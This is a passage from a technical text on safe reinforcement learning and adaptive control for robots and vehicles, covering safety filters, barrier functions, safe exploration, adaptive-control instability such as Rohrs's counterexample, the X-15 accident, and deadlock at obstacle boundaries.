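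A *constrained Markov decision process* instead puts a limit on the expected cost:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k\gamma^k r(x_k,u_k)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k c(x_k)\right]\le b.$$

If a collision costs 1 and ends the run, a budget of $b = 0.01$ permits a collision in one run out of a hundred. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that such a limit allows rare catastrophic failures on individual runs. A budget of zero would rule them out, but a learner that estimates costs from a finite number of runs can't confirm that it meets such a budget. The expected cost also depends on the conditions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Turning Safety into Competence* that a robot may stay within its budget against the opponents it trained with but exceed it against a new one.

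The third addition is a hard safety filter. Only the filter ensures forward invariance, and only if the premises of the invariance theorem hold, including feasibility at every step. Kim lists relying on hard constraints without proving that they remain feasible as a common fallacy, along with relying on reward penalties.

Kim's crowd-navigation study separates the effect of a penalty from that of a filter. Among 20 moving obstacles, the penalty lowered the collision rate by about 4 percentage points, and a filter used during operation lowered it by almost 9. If the episodes are independent, the penalty's effect is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance, while the filter's is almost four. Adding the penalty to the filter lowered the rate by a further percentage point, which is well within the noise. Kim calls the penalised policy "safety-informed" because other objectives can still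 override safety. Collision rates rose for all four combinations of penalty and filter as the crowd grew from 10 to 20 obstacles, so a rate measured in one crowd is not an upper bound for a denser one.

### Expanding the region by testing near its edge

A fixed filter confines the learner to the region the designer could justify beforehand. *Safe exploration* enlarges that region. The learner starts from a small set known to be safe, tests near its edge, and adds only what the results support.

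The step from tested to untested cases needs a smoothness premise. Suppose the vehicle always starts braking 6 m from the wall, and the engineer wants to know how fast it may approach. Nobody has measured its braking strength, which is really 2 m/s². The engineer does trust that each extra 1 m/s of speed uses up at most $L = 3$ m of clearance. If a test at speed $v$ leaves a clearance of at least $\ell$, then every speed up to $v+\ell/L$ is safe. With clearance measurements accurate to 10 cm:

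| Test speed | Measured clearance | Speeds the test supports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 5.00 m | up to 3.63 m/s |
| 3.63 m/s | 2.71 m | up to 4.50 m/s |
| 4.50 m/s | 0.94 m | up to 4.78 m/s |
| 4.78 m/s | 0.29 m | up to 4.84 m/s |

The true limit is 4.90 m/s. The steps get shorter as the tests approach it, and no test puts the vehicle at risk, because the previous test already showed that its speed is safe.

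All of this depends on $L$, and tests inside the region can't confirm what $L$ assumes about behavior outside it. An engineer who assumes 1.5 m instead of 3 m would conclude from the first test that every speed up to 5.27 m/s is safe. A second test at that speed would end in a collision with the wall at 1.9 m/s. The first test wouldn't reveal the error, because around 2 m/s an extra 1 m/s uses up only about 1 m.

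SafeOpt is an early algorithm of this kind. According to Oh and colleagues, it models the unknown function it is optimising as a Gaussian process and uses confidence bounds to judge whether an untried decision is safe. The kernel sets how smooth the function is assumed to be, as $L$ does in the example. If the kernel assumes too much smoothness, the confidence bounds are too narrow at untried settings and the same accident can happen.

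Berkenkamp and colleagues applied the idea to regions of states in 2017. They learn a *Lyapunov function* from data, a function $V$ that is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and decreases as the system moves. If $V$ decreases at every state with $0 < V(x)\le c$, a system that starts in this set never leaves it and, under mild conditions, settles at the target. The set is therefore forward invariant and stable, and it is part of the target's *region of attraction*. As new data reduce the uncertainty about the dynamics, the method can verify the decrease for a larger $c$, which expands the region.

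*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* criticises Gaussian-process exploration methods from the same period for analysing only regions of attraction and leaving out constraints on the state. A drone that starts anywhere in such a region may return to its hover point along a path that runs through a wall. Choosing $c$ small enough that the whole region lies inside the constraint set removes the problem but makes the region smaller.

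According to Oh and colleagues, model-based safe learning generally requires a coarse model of the dynamics and an initial safe set with a backup controller. Its guarantees hold with high probability rather than certainty, and Gaussian processes limit how far it scales. Later methods kept some of these requirements and limits. Koller and colleagues used a Gaussian-process model in a predictive controller that plans to satisfy the constraints with high probability while the policy improves. Schoellig and colleagues describe safe tuning of existing controllers as an active research direction. Tuning typically involves a few to several tens of parameters, far fewer than a neural network has.

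The alternative is to not send the machine to unexplored states at all. Cohen and Belta (2023), in *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions*, learn a model of the system while it runs, evaluate that model at states the system has not visited, and use the simulated results to learn how valuable those states are. On the real system they add a safeguarding term to the learned action,

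$$u = k(x,t) - c_b\, g(x)^\top \nabla B(x)^\top,$$

where $c_b$ is a positive gain and $B$ is a barrier function that is zero at the target and infinite at the boundary. Safety then doesn't depend on whether the learning converges, which is the main advantage over methods that learn the safety certificate and the policy together. But the region stays fixed, and the term can grow beyond what real actuators deliver. Cohen and Belta warn of this for small $c_b$, with which the push comes late and hard. Exploration in a model also can't discover that the model is wrong about a place the machine never goes.

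### Which action the learner should remember

When a filter replaces an action that the learner proposed, the next state follows from the replacement, but the learner could record either action. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), an *on-policy* algorithm, which learns only from data that its current policy generates, must record its proposed action with the outcome of the filter's action. This treats the filter as part of the environment. An *off-policy* algorithm can learn from other policies' data, so it may instead treat the filter as an expert and record the filter's action.

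*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using the executed action to train the critic, the network that estimates future reward. Otherwise, the critic attributes outcomes to actions that the machine never took. The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, because a proposal to coast has a definite outcome as long as the same filter is applied to it, and a critic can learn the value of that proposal.

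When the boundary moves, stored records of proposed actions can become false. For example, with the vehicle 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s and $\alpha(h)=h$ in the barrier condition, a filter that assumes a braking strength of 1 m/s² changes a proposal to coast into braking at 0.5 m/s². If the assumed strength is then raised to 2 m/s², which expands the region, the filter lets the vehicle coast. A stored record that pairs "coast" with the result of braking is now false, but one that pairs "brake at 0.5 m/s²" with that result is still true because the vehicle itself has not changed. This is a good reason to store executed actions when an off-policy learner has a large memory and its boundary is expected to move. On-policy algorithms are less affected because they discard old data as the policy changes.

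Neither kind of record helps with states that an expansion has just opened. The old filter kept the machine out of them, so the memory contains no data about them.

### A drone that learned from zero

The first flight in *A General Safety Framework* shows how interventions slow learning. The drone had the same task and initial disturbance bound as in the later flight that recomputed the region, but here the region stayed fixed. The policy was a weighted sum of quantities such as position error and speed, and the team set all the weights to zero.

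With zero weights, the policy commanded no thrust, so the drone went into free fall. A fall from the upper target height of 1.5 m takes about 0.55 s, which is too short for the policy to learn anything. At the boundary of the region, the filter applied full thrust, and the drone ended up hovering just above the floor. For the next few seconds, the drone stayed near the boundary, and the policy briefly regained control each time the filter pushed the drone back inside, but it mostly failed.

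The algorithm was on-policy, and the data it collected while the filter was in control contained little information about the effect of its own commands. An untrained policy triggers many interventions, which deprive it of the data it needs to improve. The policy first made the drone climb towards its target at about 40 s. After that, it kept control for longer and learned faster. By about 60 s, the drone was roughly following the target, and the filter intervened only during the fast descents.

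The drone never crashed, which is impressive given how it started, but this was a single flight with a policy that has few parameters. The later flight began with hand-tuned weights, so neither flight tests an untrained policy inside a moving boundary.

### Filtering during training or only in operation

An engineer can avoid this slow start by training without a filter, in simulation, and adding the filter afterwards. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared this with filtering from the beginning, in simulation and on a small Crazyflie drone. They studied three changes to training:

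- The filter corrects every action during training.
- The reward loses an amount proportional to $\|u-u_{\text{safe}}\|^2$, the squared size of the filter's correction.
- Each episode starts from a state where the filter's optimisation has a solution.

The changes cut the data needed, removed constraint violations during training, and improved final performance with the filter on. They also reduced chattering, the rapid back-and-forth between policy and filter. In one flight, a policy trained without the filter followed its path poorly because its training had not included the filter's interventions. The policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly.

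Unlike a collision penalty, a correction penalty signals that an action was unsafe, and by how much, before anything has gone wrong. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that it still does not guarantee that the final policy proposes only safe actions. They keep the filter on during operation and warn that a policy may come to depend on it.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured that dependence. They trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles, with a filter, with a penalty, with both, or with neither. Their penalty covers violations of the barrier condition as well as the size of the correction. They then counted successes in 1,000 random test environments:

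| Training | Success with a filter in operation | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only a filter performs far worse once the filter is removed, and worse than a policy that never had one. This is likely because the filter prevented the collisions that would have taught the policy to stay clear, so the collision penalty in the ordinary reward almost never applied.

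Yang and colleagues credit the combination of filter and penalty for policies that remain safe without the filter, but in their results the penalty accounts for most of the benefit. When the policies are tested without a filter, training with both beats training with the penalty alone by 0.8 percentage points, less than one standard error. The advantage is clearer, at 91.7% against 87.6%, when the robot's velocity is randomly disturbed. The standard errors cover only the choice of test environments, so another training run might change any of these figures.

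The top row has no result for ordinary training with a filter added only in operation, which is the result an engineer would most like to see. Kim's study includes that condition but none with a filter during training. The point robot in *CBF-RL* is also driftless, so its success with a filter is weak evidence for machines with inertia.

Oh and colleagues compared filtering actions throughout training with two methods that use no filter. One was constrained policy optimization, a standard algorithm for expected-cost limits, and the other ended the episode at a violation. A simulated car had either to reach a goal among pillars or to circle quickly inside a square wall. One filter simulated its backup policy before each action and accepted the action only if the car could still reach a known safe state, such as a standstill. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, each lasting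 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circling task. A second filter, which needed less computation and relied on a learned safety value, allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method. The filtered methods' final rewards matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

On the circling task, the simulating filter also made learning much faster. That task rewards driving fast close to the wall, so an unfiltered learner wastes many attempts on crashes. The effect was smaller when the car had to reach a goal, since the direct route was often clear anyway. Whether a filter speeds up learning therefore depends on how often the task pushes the policy towards the boundary, and on whether the policy can already keep control for a while, which the untrained drone's policy could not.

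Using a safety filter during training doesn't by itself prevent failed episodes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a study of a drifting car, the filter sped up learning and raised the average reward. But early in training, despite heavy corrections, the car still strayed so far from its path that the episodes ended prematurely. The corrections became smaller as the policy improved.

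Wu, Yang and colleagues applied the scheme to contests between robots. They first trained a filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policy with the filter in place, and kept the same filter in operation. In a simulated game, two four-legged robots each tried to reach the other's end of a 5.2 by 3 m field, and a robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Over 3,900 trials per pairing, the method had the highest win rate of the nine methods compared and lost by the smallest margin against its strongest opponent. The comparison supports separating safety from play, although the filter is itself a neural network with no proof of safety.

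### When the boundary changes after training

Oh and colleagues give a theoretical reason to keep the same filter in both phases. Call a filter $\varphi$ *perfect* if it always keeps the system in the largest safe region and leaves every safe action unchanged. The learner then trains in a filtered environment with

$$P_\varphi(\cdot\mid x,u)=P(\cdot\mid x,\varphi(x,u)),\qquad r_\varphi(x,u)=r(x,\varphi(x,u)),$$

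where $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state. Whatever the policy proposes, the system stays safe. Every safe policy also earns the same reward in the filtered environment as outside it, because the filter never touches its actions. The best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, is therefore as good as the best safe policy overall. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges here.

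The theorem assumes that the filter, the dynamics and the reward do not change over time. A moving boundary violates this assumption because each update of $\varphi$ changes $P_\varphi$. If the estimated region is too small, the learner finds the best policy for that region and has to learn again after an expansion. If the estimated region includes states outside the true region, the safety claim fails too.

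*FAITH* (2026) trains the filter and the policy at the same time, so the boundary moves throughout training. It holds the filter fixed during each policy update, which gives the learner a consistent environment for that update but doesn't show whether the next boundary is correct. *FAITH* proves an equivalence result for a perfect filter, but states that this is no guarantee for the deployed controller, whose filter is only an approximation.

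The damage from a wrong update depends on what the policy has learned. Suppose the vehicle can brake at only 1 m/s², but a false expansion raises the estimate of its braking capacity to 2 m/s². One policy always proposes to continue at 4 m/s and relies on a filter to brake at the boundary. Before the update, the filter starts braking 8 m from the wall, and the vehicle stops just in time. After the update, the filter starts braking at 4 m, and the vehicle hits the wall. A second policy has learned to brake fully from 9 m, so it stops 1 m short of the wall under either filter.

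Even when the expansion is genuine, the cautious policy continues to brake at 9 m although 4 m would be enough, and a correction penalty during training strengthens this tendency. The policy also collects no data near the new boundary, so the program gets no evidence for or against the expansion. Safe exploration therefore requires choosing tests deliberately instead of waiting for the policy to reach the boundary by chance.

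The roles reverse when the region contracts. The policy that leaves braking to the filter adapts at once if the vehicle is still inside the new region, because the filter brakes earlier. The policy that brakes on its own now encounters interventions in states where it has never experienced them, much like a policy trained without a filter.

Removing the filter means the controller can no longer respond quickly when the boundary changes. Yang and colleagues used their combined training on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs up to 30 cm high without a filter. The robot's information about its boundary is stored in its network's weights, so if a motor weakens, a new estimate of the motor's strength doesn't change the robot's behavior until somebody retrains the policy.

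## Oscillation, drift and deadlock

A filter that updates its own boundary contains two feedback loops. In the first, the filter measures the state and corrects the action. In the second, data from the resulting motion change the estimate or the boundary, which changes the next action. Even if each loop works well alone, the two together can oscillate, drift to extreme values or bring the machine to a halt.

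### A filter that drives the state out

The second loop can even defeat a filter that meets the usual barrier condition at every moment. Taylor and Ames show this with a point on a line that must stay within $x^2 \le 1$ while an unknown constant push $\theta$ acts on it:

$$\dot x = \theta + u, \qquad h_a = 1 - x^2.$$

The update law is the one from their theorem, here $\dot{\hat\theta} = 2\gamma x$. But they keep the term $\alpha(h_a)$ from the ordinary barrier condition, which the theorem leaves out, and use the action $u = -\hat\theta + \tfrac12 x\,\alpha(1-x^2)$. With the parameter error $\tilde\theta = \theta - \hat\theta$, the closed loop is

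$$\dot x = \tilde\theta + \tfrac12 x\,\alpha(1-x^2), \qquad \dot{\tilde\theta} = -2\gamma x.$$

Now follow the quantity $E = \tfrac12\tilde\theta^2 + \gamma x^2$. Its rate of change is $\tilde\theta(-2\gamma x) + 2\gamma x\tilde\theta + \gamma x^2\alpha(1-x^2)$. The first two terms cancel, which leaves

$$\dot E = \gamma x^2\,\alpha(1-x^2).$$

This is positive whenever the point is strictly inside the region and away from the centre. $E$ cannot grow forever while the point stays inside, because $x$ is bounded there, so the growth would have to go into $\tilde\theta$, and a large $\tilde\theta$ pushes the point out. $E$ cannot level off either, because the point would have to rest at the centre with no parameter error, where $E$ is zero, or on the boundary, where the error keeps changing and sets it moving again. So the point eventually leaves the region from every start except the exact centre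 with a perfect estimate.

Outside, $\alpha$ is negative and $E$ falls. The growth inside and the loss outside balance on a closed orbit. Taylor and Ames use Liénard's theorem, a classical result on oscillators, to prove that exactly one such orbit exists, that it is stable, and that it crosses the boundary.

The simulation uses $\alpha(r) = 10r$ and $\gamma = 26$, and starts at $x = 0.2$ with a parameter error of 1. For a linear $\alpha$, rescaling turns the loop into the Van der Pol oscillator, whose amplitude hardly depends on its settings. The point therefore eventually swings 15% to 17% past the boundary, whatever the gains. With the simulated values, each full cycle takes about 0.9 s.

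The gain is twice the theorem's minimum, the system starts well inside the safe region, and the input is unlimited. But the protected quantity $h = h_a - \tilde\theta^2/(2\gamma)$, here $1 - E/\gamma$, is assumed never to decrease, and this assumption fails. The $\alpha$ term lets $h$ fall below zero while $h_a$ is still positive. The boundary never moves in this example, so updating the estimate is enough to cause the oscillation.

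Dropping the $\alpha$ term restores safety but not stability. The action becomes $u = -\hat\theta$, $E$ stays constant, and the point oscillates inside the region indefinitely, with a period of 0.87 s at $\gamma = 26$. It settles only if the learned controller adds damping, for example by proposing $u = -\hat\theta - kx$ with $k > 0$. Fisher and colleagues note that the later robust adaptive version was designed partly to remove jitter.

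### Fast adaptation and slow actuators

Damping solves the problem only if the actuator responds at once. Suppose instead that the actual push follows the command with a lag of $\tau$ seconds, which the model leaves out. The loop's characteristic equation is then

$$\tau s^3 + s^2 + ks + 2\gamma = 0,$$

and its solutions decay only if $\gamma < k/(2\tau)$. With $k = 1$ per second and a lag of 0.05 s, the gain has to stay below 10. But for a start at $x = 0.2$ with a parameter error of up to 5, the safety theorem needs a gain of at least 13. No gain satisfies both.

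This conflict does not appear in the safety proof because the proof rests on the assumption that the model contains all the dynamics. The designer can avoid the conflict by narrowing the initial uncertainty, since the lower bound on the gain falls with the square of the error. At a worst error of 4, a gain of 8.3 is enough. More damping or a faster actuator also helps. Raising the gain makes the oscillation worse, although it looks like the cautious choice in the safety theorem.

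### Drift

An estimate can also drift slowly while the machine appears to work perfectly. Taylor and Ames do not even require it to stay bounded. For example, the vehicle on the ramp might instead run on a level floor, with the region drawn for braking at 1.6 m/s², a slope estimate that starts at zero and a gain of 0.1. The estimate then rises on every approach to the wall but doesn't fall when the vehicle backs away, because speed has no effect on the barrier function during backing and the update is therefore zero.

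A vehicle that moves back and forth therefore keeps raising its estimate of gravity's pull. After a total of 12.8 m of approach, the estimate equals the 1.6 m/s² of braking, so the program calculates that the vehicle can no longer stop. The estimated safe region for an approaching vehicle is then empty, although the floor is still level. A barrier function that is flat except near the boundary slows this process because only motion near the boundary raises the estimate.

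Estimators that respond to prediction error can also drift if they lack persistent excitation. The data then determine only some combinations of the parameters, and noise can shift the estimates of the others.

### Rohrs's counterexample

The best-known demonstration comes from Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein, who published it in the early 1980s. Their controller was designed for a first-order system with the transfer function $2/(s+1)$, where $s$ stands for differentiation. The real system also had a fast, well-damped response that the designer had ignored:

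$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

The control law is $u = k_r r - ky$, for a command $r$ and output $y$. The output should follow a reference model, $\dot y_m = -3y_m + 3r$. With the error $e = y - y_m$, the gains adapt by

$$\dot k = e\,y, \qquad \dot k_r = -e\,r.$$

The gains start at $k = 0.65$ and $k_r = 1.14$. The simplified system is stable for every positive feedback gain $k$, and the classical theorem guarantees that its error vanishes, but the real system's loop becomes unstable once $k$ exceeds 17.03.

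Rohrs and colleagues applied the command $r = 0.3 + 1.85\sin(16.1t)$. At 16.1 radians per second, the real system delays its response by half a cycle, so the output moves opposite to the input. The update law raises $k_r$ to improve the match, but this makes the match worse, so it keeps raising $k_r$. The steady part of the output then becomes too large, and the law raises $k$ in response until $k$ passes 17 and the output diverges.

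Disturbances at the output can also cause instability, even when the command is constant. Suppose the command is 1 and the sensor error is $0.5\sin(16.1t)$. The output then has the right average whenever $2k_r = 1 + 2k$. The gains $k = 1$ and $k_r = 1.5$ meet this condition, and so do 10 and 10.5, so the data cannot be used to distinguish such pairs. The product $e\,y$ contains the square of the sensor error, which is never negative, so the noise pushes $k$ steadily upwards. Averaged over a cycle, both gains rise at about 0.07 per second at first. The gain $k$ reaches its stability limit after roughly 80 s, although the average output is almost exactly right for most of that time.

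In other systems, the oscillation can supply the missing information. The parameter estimates then return to sensible values and the system settles, but the data become uninformative again and the drift restarts. Control theorists call this cycle *bursting*. A long quiet run is therefore poor evidence of stability, because the parameters drift during quiet periods.

### The X-15 accident

A fatal accident had already shown how dangerous an oscillating adaptive controller can be. One of the three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft carried the MH-96, a controller that adjusted its own gains. On 15 November 1967 that aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident with loss of crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

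The MH-96, the X-15's adaptive flight control system, raised its gain until the system began to oscillate near instability, then held the oscillation below a preset size. It was searching for a stability limit rather than the boundary of a safe region in the sense used here. This method kept the response nearly constant across very different flight conditions, without accurate advance knowledge of the aerodynamics. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports high reliability over 65 flights.

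The same review lists two disadvantages. Pilot commands and stray signals could lower the gain at bad moments, because the controller responded to them as it did to an approaching instability. The gain could also exceed its critical value, and mechanical nonlinearities and electrical saturation then led to diverging motions. At high altitude, where the control surfaces have almost no air to act on, the gain rose to its maximum and had to decrease as the aircraft descended into thicker air.

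Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence for the flight:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | Launch from a B-52 at 45,000 ft |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in an experiment's motor drive disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
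| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

During the limit cycle, the control surfaces swung to the ends of their travel at their maximum rate of 26° per second. Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to the structural loads from this oscillation. They also judge that Adams would probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as procedure required.

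They attribute the accident only partly to adaptation. In their account, an electrical disturbance set it off, and management had not required environmental testing of the experiment that caused the disturbance. Neither the aircraft's systems nor ground control alerted Adams to the control problem, and his main attitude display had two modes that were easy to confuse. The spin also came before the limit cycle. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise analyses electrical, flight-control and instrument failures together. The adaptive controller's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was a contributing factor, and it became decisive in the last 17 seconds before the break-up.

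Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, are more optimistic and treat the accident mainly as a control problem. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulation reproduced the drift in heading, the spin and the limit cycle, but not the recovery from the spin. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft survived the same fault, and they conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with it.

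The simulation does not fully support that conclusion. Dydek and colleagues had no flight-recorder data and assumed the fault they simulated. In the timeline above, the disturbance ended 44 s before the limit cycle began, so a lasting loss of effectiveness on one side at best approximates what happened. The simulation supports only the narrower claim that a design accounting for actuator limits and lost effectiveness can recover from a fault when the reconstructed MH-96 cannot.

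### Projection, dead zones and leakage

Control theorists responded to drift by changing the update law. The simplest change is projection, which stops the estimate at the edge of a known range. In Rohrs's system, capping $k$ at 10 would keep it from drifting to 17. The designer has to know a range that contains the true value, and every value in that range must keep the real machine stable, because drift may well carry the estimate to the edge and leave it there.

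For the shuttling vehicle, if gravity can contribute at most 0.2 m/s², projection stops the ratchet at that value, which the estimate reaches after 3 m of approach. From then on, the filter reserves 5.7 m instead of 5 m for a stop from 4 m/s. The vehicle is no worse off than with a fixed filter designed for the steepest slope, but it has lost the benefit of adaptation.

A *dead zone* switches the update off while the error is small enough to be noise. With a threshold of 0.6, the sensor error of 0.5 in Rohrs's system no longer moves the gains. However, a real tracking error of up to 0.6 then remains uncorrected. The designer also needs a reliable bound on the noise, because the drift resumes if the noise exceeds the threshold.

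*Leakage* adds a weak pull towards a prior guess $\theta_0$:

$$\dot{\hat\theta} = (\text{update}) - \sigma(\hat\theta - \theta_0).$$

Pulling the estimate towards a prior guess at a rate $\sigma$ needs no bound on the noise. With $\sigma = 0.05$ per second and the starting gains as the prior guess, $k$ in the example settles near 2.3 instead of drifting to 17. But the pull never stops, so it biases the estimate even when the data are perfect. An estimator that would otherwise close its error at a rate of 0.5 per second settles 9% of the way from the true value to the guess. If the true slope contributes 0.2 m/s² and the guess is zero, the estimate settles at 0.18 m/s², and the safety filter reserves 7 cm too little distance to stop from 4 m/s. The prior guess in a safety filter should therefore be the most dangerous plausible value.

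The remedies also differ in how well they fit the safety proofs. When the region doesn't depend on the estimate, projection onto a convex range preserves the cancellation that removes the unknown term, because any error it introduces has the favourable sign. Fisher and colleagues prove the underlying inequality. Leakage and dead zones interfere with the cancellation, so the filter needs an extra allowance. With a slope range 0.4 m/s² wide, a gain of 0.1 and $\sigma = 0.05$, leakage can reduce the protected quantity by up to 2 cm per second. Without an allowance, this could use up a 20 cm margin in ten seconds.

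### Chattering and switching between regions

Some filters switch between the learned controller and a safe policy. Suppose a robot's learned controller moves it towards a wall at 0.5 m/s and the safe policy moves it away at the same speed. If the filter checks a fixed threshold ten times a second, the robot can reverse direction at every check, moving 5 cm each way. This chattering wears out motors and can excite the same unmodelled dynamics as a high adaptation gain.

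The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, in which the safe policy takes over at one distance and returns control at a larger one. With 20 cm between the two distances, the robot reverses at most about once every 0.4 s, and boundary noise of less than 20 cm can't trigger repeated switching by itself, but the robot loses 20 cm of space.

A quadratic-program filter has no such switch, but an unsteady boundary can also make its output jump. If the filter allows an approach speed of $2h$ metres per second and the margin $h$ changes back and forth by 10 cm, the permitted speed jumps by 0.2 m/s at every update. Smoothing the margin removes the jumps but also delays genuine contractions.

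Slower switching can also be dangerous, though less obviously. For example, a drone holding position along one axis might have two control modes for two estimated regions. Both provide damping of 0.5 m/s² per m/s of speed, but the gentle mode pulls the drone back at 1 m/s² per metre of displacement and the strict mode at 4 m/s² per metre. Each swing past the hover point is 44% as large as the one before when the gentle mode runs on its own, and 67% as large when the strict mode does.

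Suppose the program contracts the region and selects the strict mode when the drone reaches the end of a swing, then relaxes when it passes the hover point. The drone moves outwards against a weak pull and returns under a strong one, so it reaches the hover point faster than it left. Although each mode is stable on its own, switching between them this way makes the system unstable: each swing is 15% larger than the last, and the swings double in size about every 11 s.

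The standard safeguard limits how often the program may switch. Suppose each mode $i$ has a Lyapunov function $V_i$ that decays at rate $\lambda$, and that changing modes multiplies the relevant value by at most $\mu$. After a wait of $\tau$ seconds and one switch, the value has changed by a factor of at most $\mu e^{-\lambda\tau}$. This is below 1 if

$$\tau > \frac{\ln\mu}{\lambda}.$$

João Hespanha and Stephen Morse showed in 1999 that the minimum wait between switches only has to be met on average, so a few quick switches are harmless if long enough pauses offset them. With $\mu = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ per second, the average *dwell time* between switches must exceed about 2.8 s. The drone has similar values but switches every 1.1 s on average. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some systems that switch faster are still stable.

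This wait conflicts with the need to contract the region immediately. If the program detects that the brakes are weaker one second after a switch, a strict 2.8 s wait would delay the contraction by 1.8 s, during which a vehicle at 4 m/s travels more than 7 m.

An asymmetric rule reduces this conflict by having the program contract the region immediately but wait before every expansion. For two regions with these values, waiting 5.6 s before each expansion keeps the average time between switches above 2.8 s, because only one contraction can follow each expansion. The controller cannot use the additional space during the wait. The rule protects stability, but an immediate contraction can still leave the filter with no permitted action.

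### Stopping short of the goal

A machine can also stay safe and stable and never finish its task. Let a driftless robot at position $p$ propose the velocity $k(p) = p_g - p$, straight towards its goal $p_g$. When an obstacle is in the way, the filter removes the part of this velocity that points into the obstacle. If the whole velocity points into it, nothing is left and the robot stops. The filter has created a new equilibrium on the boundary wherever

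$$h(p) = 0, \qquad k(p) = -c\,\nabla h(p) \quad\text{for some } c > 0.$$

Matheus Reis, Pedro Aguiar and Paulo Tabuada showed in 2020 that quadratic programs combining a stability condition with a barrier condition can create unwanted equilibria, and that some are stable, so the system converges to them from nearby states.

Whether the robot stays stopped depends on its distance to the goal and the curvature of the boundary. Let $L$ be the distance from the stopping point to the goal and $R$ the radius of curvature of the boundary at the stopping point. If $L > R$, moving slightly sideways along the boundary brings the robot closer to the goal, so a small disturbance frees it. This is always true of a round pillar with the goal behind it. If $L < R$, moving sideways takes the robot further from the goal, so it slides back. An elliptical hedge 10 m long and 1 m thick has a radius of curvature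 of 50 m at the middle of its long side, so a robot with a goal 3 m beyond that point stops at the hedge and stays there.

Small random nudges help only at the pillar. At the hedge, the robot needs a different proposal, such as a planner's path around the end. A safety filter can't supply one because it selects the safe action closest to the current proposal.

Moving the boundary can create or remove these equilibria. Suppose a robot 0.8 m wide has to pass between two pillars that are 1 m apart. With a required clearance of 5 cm on each side, the gap is open. If a growing position error raises the clearance to 15 cm, the two forbidden areas merge, and the robot comes to rest in the notch between them. If better position data later reduce the clearance below 10 cm, the gap reopens. Shrinking the safe region can also exclude the goal, for example when a parking spot 30 cm from a wall ends up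 inside a new 50 cm margin.

If one rule shrinks the margin whenever the robot stalls and another enlarges it near obstacles, the two can form a loop. The robot stalls, the margin shrinks, the robot enters the gap, the margin grows, and the filter pushes the robot out again. Shrinking the margin is also unsafe without evidence for the smaller value, and a stall is not evidence about the position error.

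Adaptation can itself cause deadlock when the machine needs new data to expand the region but can't collect them without moving. A robot that stops because its disturbance bound is too wide takes all further measurements in the same place, so it gains little information about the states ahead. To end the deadlock, the program has to plan an informative movement inside the region already established as safe, as in safe exploration.

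### Proofs of safety and boundedness together

Recent work proves more than invariance, but its assumptions exclude several of the failures above. For the error-based buffer, Fisher and colleagues' main theorem guarantees that, for any positive adaptation gain, the machine stays safe, the buffer vanishes and all the machine's states remain bounded.

Besides matched uncertainty and unlimited input, the proof requires a measurable state and constant parameters in a known convex set. Projection keeps the parameter estimate inside that set. To keep the filter's command bounded, the proof also requires that the region the filter enforces on the reference model is bounded, and that the safety condition already holds, with room for the largest possible buffer, wherever the input has little effect on the barrier function.

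The gain $\gamma$ can be chosen freely only if the model is complete. With no initial tracking error and a suitably scaled Lyapunov function, the theorem bounds the tracking error by the largest possible parameter error divided by $\sqrt\gamma$. If the largest possible parameter error is 0.4, raising the gain from 1 to 16 cuts the bound from 0.4 to 0.1. The bound therefore favours fast adaptation, but the theorem doesn't cover actuator lag or persistent sensor noise, and the underlying controller belongs to the same family as the one Rohrs and colleagues destabilised.

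Kamaldar proves that all signals are *uniformly ultimately bounded* under the composite method, meaning that after some time they enter a set of known size and remain there. The parameters must again be constant with a known bound, and the weight $\kappa$ on the stability term must satisfy a condition the designer can compute, but safety holds for any positive $\kappa$. Kamaldar leaves for future work an extension that uses leakage to handle slowly changing parameters.

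Neither theorem rules out deadlock. Fisher and colleagues define success as following the desired trajectory with a finite final error that does not depend on the parameter uncertainty. A robot that stops 3 m short of its goal can meet that definition and also remain inside an ultimate bound. Both theorems also keep the safe region fixed while the estimate changes, so they do not establish stability for a boundary that moves with the estimate.

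## Distribution shift and mistaken widening

A filter can be feasible and stable but still enforce the wrong region because the program widened that region based on evidence that no longer applies. The usual cause is *distribution shift*, a change in operating conditions that makes earlier data unrepresentative. It does the most harm after an expansion, when the learned controller may already be operating in the added space.

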